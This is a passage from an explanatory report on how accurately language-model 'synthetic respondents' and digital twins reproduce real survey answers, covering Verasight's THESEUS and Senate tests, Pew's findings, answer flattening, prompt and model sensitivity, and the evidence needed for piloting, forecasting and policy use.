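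The average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulated partisans were too close to an even split, with Democrats not far enough to the left and Republicans not far enough to the right. These opposite errors partly cancel in the total.

In Pew's September 2026 test, by contrast, Smith and colleagues report that digital twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, compared with high-quality polls. The twins did especially badly on Republicans and Black adults.

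The way Verasight built its personas may explain the difference. It used separate models to predict each persona's party, ideology and past vote from demographic traits and location. Suppose these models give a man in Ohio a 60 percent chance of being a Republican and a 60 percent chance of having voted for Trump. If the program draws his party and his vote independently, only 60 percent of the simulated Republicans like him will have voted for Trump, far fewer than among real Republicans. A language model that played these personas perfectly would still make Republicans too moderate. This would be a composition error, because the simulated population would have the wrong combinations of traits.

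Verasight attributes 3.6 points of its overall error to these added traits and the other 3.0 to the language model. That division is doubtful, because average errors from two sources do not simply add up. A better test would give GPT-5.4 the actual party, ideology and vote of real respondents. Any errors that remained within each party would have to come from the language model or the prompt.

Pew also relies on interviews with people, so it is not a disinterested judge either. Recht asks why one should trust the online panel more than the simulation when the two disagree. Panels do have faults, and Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling acknowledges that bogus respondents seriously affect some polls. But if a simulation gives nearly everyone the same answer while many panel respondents choose another, a faulty panel is an unlikely explanation unless a large share of those respondents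 are bogus.

Companies that make digital twins can reply that a twin's quality depends on the data behind it. YouGov (2026) argues that its approach is better because it has rich, continuously updated information about real people. This is a reasonable objection to judging every product by THESEUS, where a statistical model filled in the personas' politics. It is a weaker reply to Pew, which tested digital twins. In either case, a buyer should ask for errors by group, on questions the seller did not choose. Comparisons of several vendors have begun to appear, including one that the market-research firm KS&R (2026) released in November.

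Researchers need enough real people in each group to check the simulated answers against. With 100 respondents, chance alone moves a figure of 50 percent by about 4 points on average, so a 5-point gap between the simulated and real figures is weak evidence that the simulation is wrong.

### The spread of answers and the links between them

Ku and colleagues checked for flattening by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little. The ratio averaged 0.85, 0.84 and 0.67 for the three language models and 0.72 for the random forest.

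The forest's low ratio shows that flattening is not unique to language models. On the question of whether it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament, the language models' ratios were between 0.32 and 0.46, and the forest's was 0.20.

The average ratio can hide questions on which the models' answers are more spread out than people's. On a scale from independence to unification with China, two of the three models had ratios of 1.12 and 1.24. The models chose the exact answer only 23 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on such a sensitive subject, but hedging would normally push answers towards the middle. A researcher should therefore report the ratio for each question and look at the full distribution for any question that matters to the result.

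Because simulated people's opinions often fit together too neatly, the links between answers need their own check, such as Libovický's comparison of correlation tables.

If each persona copies a real person, the researcher can also check whether it answers like that person. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study that found these "digital twins" do not yet match their originals. *Synthetic respondents*, a table of published research, includes a study of 164 outcomes from 19 preregistered experiments in which the correlation between twins and their human originals averaged only 0.20. That may be acceptable for a firm estimating how many customers would buy a product, but not for one deciding which customers to contact.

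### Questions newer than the training data

The answers to an old survey may be in a model's training data, so a good score on that survey could come from memorization. THESEUS's errors varied widely between questions, and Verasight attributes some of the largest to missing knowledge of recent events. The table shows eight of the 16 questions. Its last column converts Verasight's error into the share of simulated answers that were misplaced, because averaging the error over options makes questions with many options look more accurate.

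| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of tax money | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and families with high incomes | 6 | 6.1 points | 18% |
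| Choice between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

THESEUS did well on the first two questions, which pollsters ask constantly and where party, ideology and past vote explain over 95 percent of the variation in answers. It did much worse on the three questions about tariffs, taxes and the budget, which would interest an economist most. The error was fairly small on the question about Iran but large on the one about deportation, a long-standing issue, so newness does not fully explain the errors.

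To judge whether an error is large, Verasight estimated chance error by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people at random from its own interviews and measuring how far each sample was from the whole. The errors for Congress and Trump were close to this level, but those for most other questions were well above it. An average error of 6.6 points is about what a random sample of 30 people would give for an option that 30 percent of people choose. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

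Giving the personas current news made their answers worse on most questions, because they all moved towards the picture of public opinion in the news summary. It helped more to ask GPT-5.4 to research a question and estimate the national result, and then to move the personas' answers halfway towards that estimate. But GPT-5.4 may find published polls on the same question, so the improvement should not count as evidence that the personas are realistic.

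An election is a stricter test because the result does not exist when the language model makes its prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a model of the population adjusted to match the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures on party membership. GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day, then compared them with polling averages from the same date and with the early returns.

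| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without that average | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, whose square equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The third row follows from this and shows that much of the simulation's disadvantage came from an error shared by all the states. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) confirms that real polls erred in the same direction, generally understating the Democrats' advantage.

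The simulated voters were too Republican, which is unexpected from models whose default answers lean left. One possible cause is that the personas reflected the 2024 electorate too closely. Verasight found the largest errors among young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, the voters whose choice is hardest to infer from the past. Most differences between demographic groups were in the right direction in the simulation (a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll) but were too small.

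Fourteen races from a single election are too few to measure the gap between the two methods precisely. But the simulation needed results from earlier elections and real surveys to reach this accuracy, and elections are among the most heavily studied topics in public opinion. Another useful baseline would be each state's 2024 result, shifted by the same amount in every state to match the national mood.

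### Rewording the prompt and changing the model

Researchers should repeat the whole simulation with several reasonable versions of the prompt. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, the 2024 paper on ChatGPT and the American National Election Studies, reports that minor changes in wording alter the distribution of answers. In the THESEUS test, asking GPT-5.4 to reason through each persona's politics and background before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding thousands of personas had a much smaller effect.

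Some instructions also contain assumptions about the result. Verasight's prompt told GPT-5.4 that people answer "don't know" 18 to 35 percent of the time on unfamiliar policy questions, and 2 to 5 percent of the time on presidential approval. This instruction is sensible, since an earlier version had produced almost no "don't know" answers to a question about housing and zoning. But it means the simulated share of undecided people partly repeats what Verasight already believed. Anyone who puts such percentages in a prompt should vary them to see how much the other results change.

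Changing the language model can matter even more. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* found that average errors in Verasight's first study ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a London School of Economics dissertation, compared three models with 600 people in the United States and Egypt. The choice of model had a notable effect, while the amount of detail in the prompt had little. All the simulations were considerably less accurate for Egypt, so a test against American respondents would have been a poor guide to their accuracy there.

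A larger model is not necessarily a safer choice. In the Taiwanese test, Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, did slightly better than gpt-oss, with 120 billion, perhaps because Qwen's training included more Chinese text.

When two models disagree about the conclusion, the researcher has good reason not to rely on either, though models that agree may still share the same mistake. When Verasight combined a GPT model with a Claude model, the overall error hardly changed.

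### How much evidence each use needs

Piloting a questionnaire on simulated respondents requires the least evidence, because real people will still answer the final version. A researcher can first test them on an old questionnaire whose faults real respondents exposed, and see whether they have trouble with the same questions. If they reveal most of the faults without too many false alarms, they are useful for piloting even if their politics are unrepresentative. Researchers should not use them to choose between two wordings, because models react to rewording differently from people.

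The evidence for using models to compare hypotheses is fairly encouraging. Ku and colleagues cite a study of 70 preregistered experiments in which GPT-4's simulated effects had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. Recht, who is otherwise sceptical, calls language models excellent at prediction and points to new work by Eva Vivalt on randomised trials published in 2026. But a model can forecast a trial's result without simulating its participants realistically, so these successes are only indirect evidence for a silicon sample. Models also rank outcomes better than they estimate their size. *Synthetic respondents* describes simulated shoppers who ranked products reliably but whose answers varied too little to give absolute levels of demand. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites evidence that models tend to overestimate the effects of experiments.

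Before using a simulation in this way, a researcher should test it on several past experiments in the same field whose results appeared after the model's training ended. It should predict the direction and order of the effects better than a simple rule, such as assuming that every treatment works a little. The predicted order should also stay the same when the prompt and model change. The simulation can then help decide which two or three of twenty ideas to test on people, but the size of the effect has to come from the human experiment.

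Estimating a population figure requires human answers to the same question, from a sample good enough to correct the simulated ones. Adding simulated answers to the human ones may improve precision only slightly. If the correlation between the two is 0.20, as in the study of digital twins, then 500 interviews combined with 10,000 simulated people, with the simulated answers weighted optimally, are only about as precise as 520 interviews alone. A simulated figure without new interviews might be acceptable if the same method has a long record of small errors on similar, recent questions. Presidential approval may meet that standard, but it is already polled often. For a new tax or an unfamiliar policy, the errors in Verasight's tests are too large to justify skipping interviews, and any published figure should at least come with the method's past error on questions of that kind.

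Policy decisions need the strongest evidence, because the people harmed by a mistake may belong to the groups that models simulate worst. Before relying on a simulation of a benefit cut, for example, a government should have interviews with recipients and data on how similar households behaved after an earlier cut. The simulation should reproduce that behaviour for each main group, using only information from before the earlier cut. Its conclusion should also hold with another model and with reasonable changes to the assumptions about prices and wages.

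Even accurate simulated answers would not show that the government had consulted the public. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that a policy's legitimacy often depends on giving a voice to the people it affects most, and predicting their answers cannot do that. Simulated claimants could help officials prepare questions for a consultation on the benefit cut, but officials would still have to consult real claimants.
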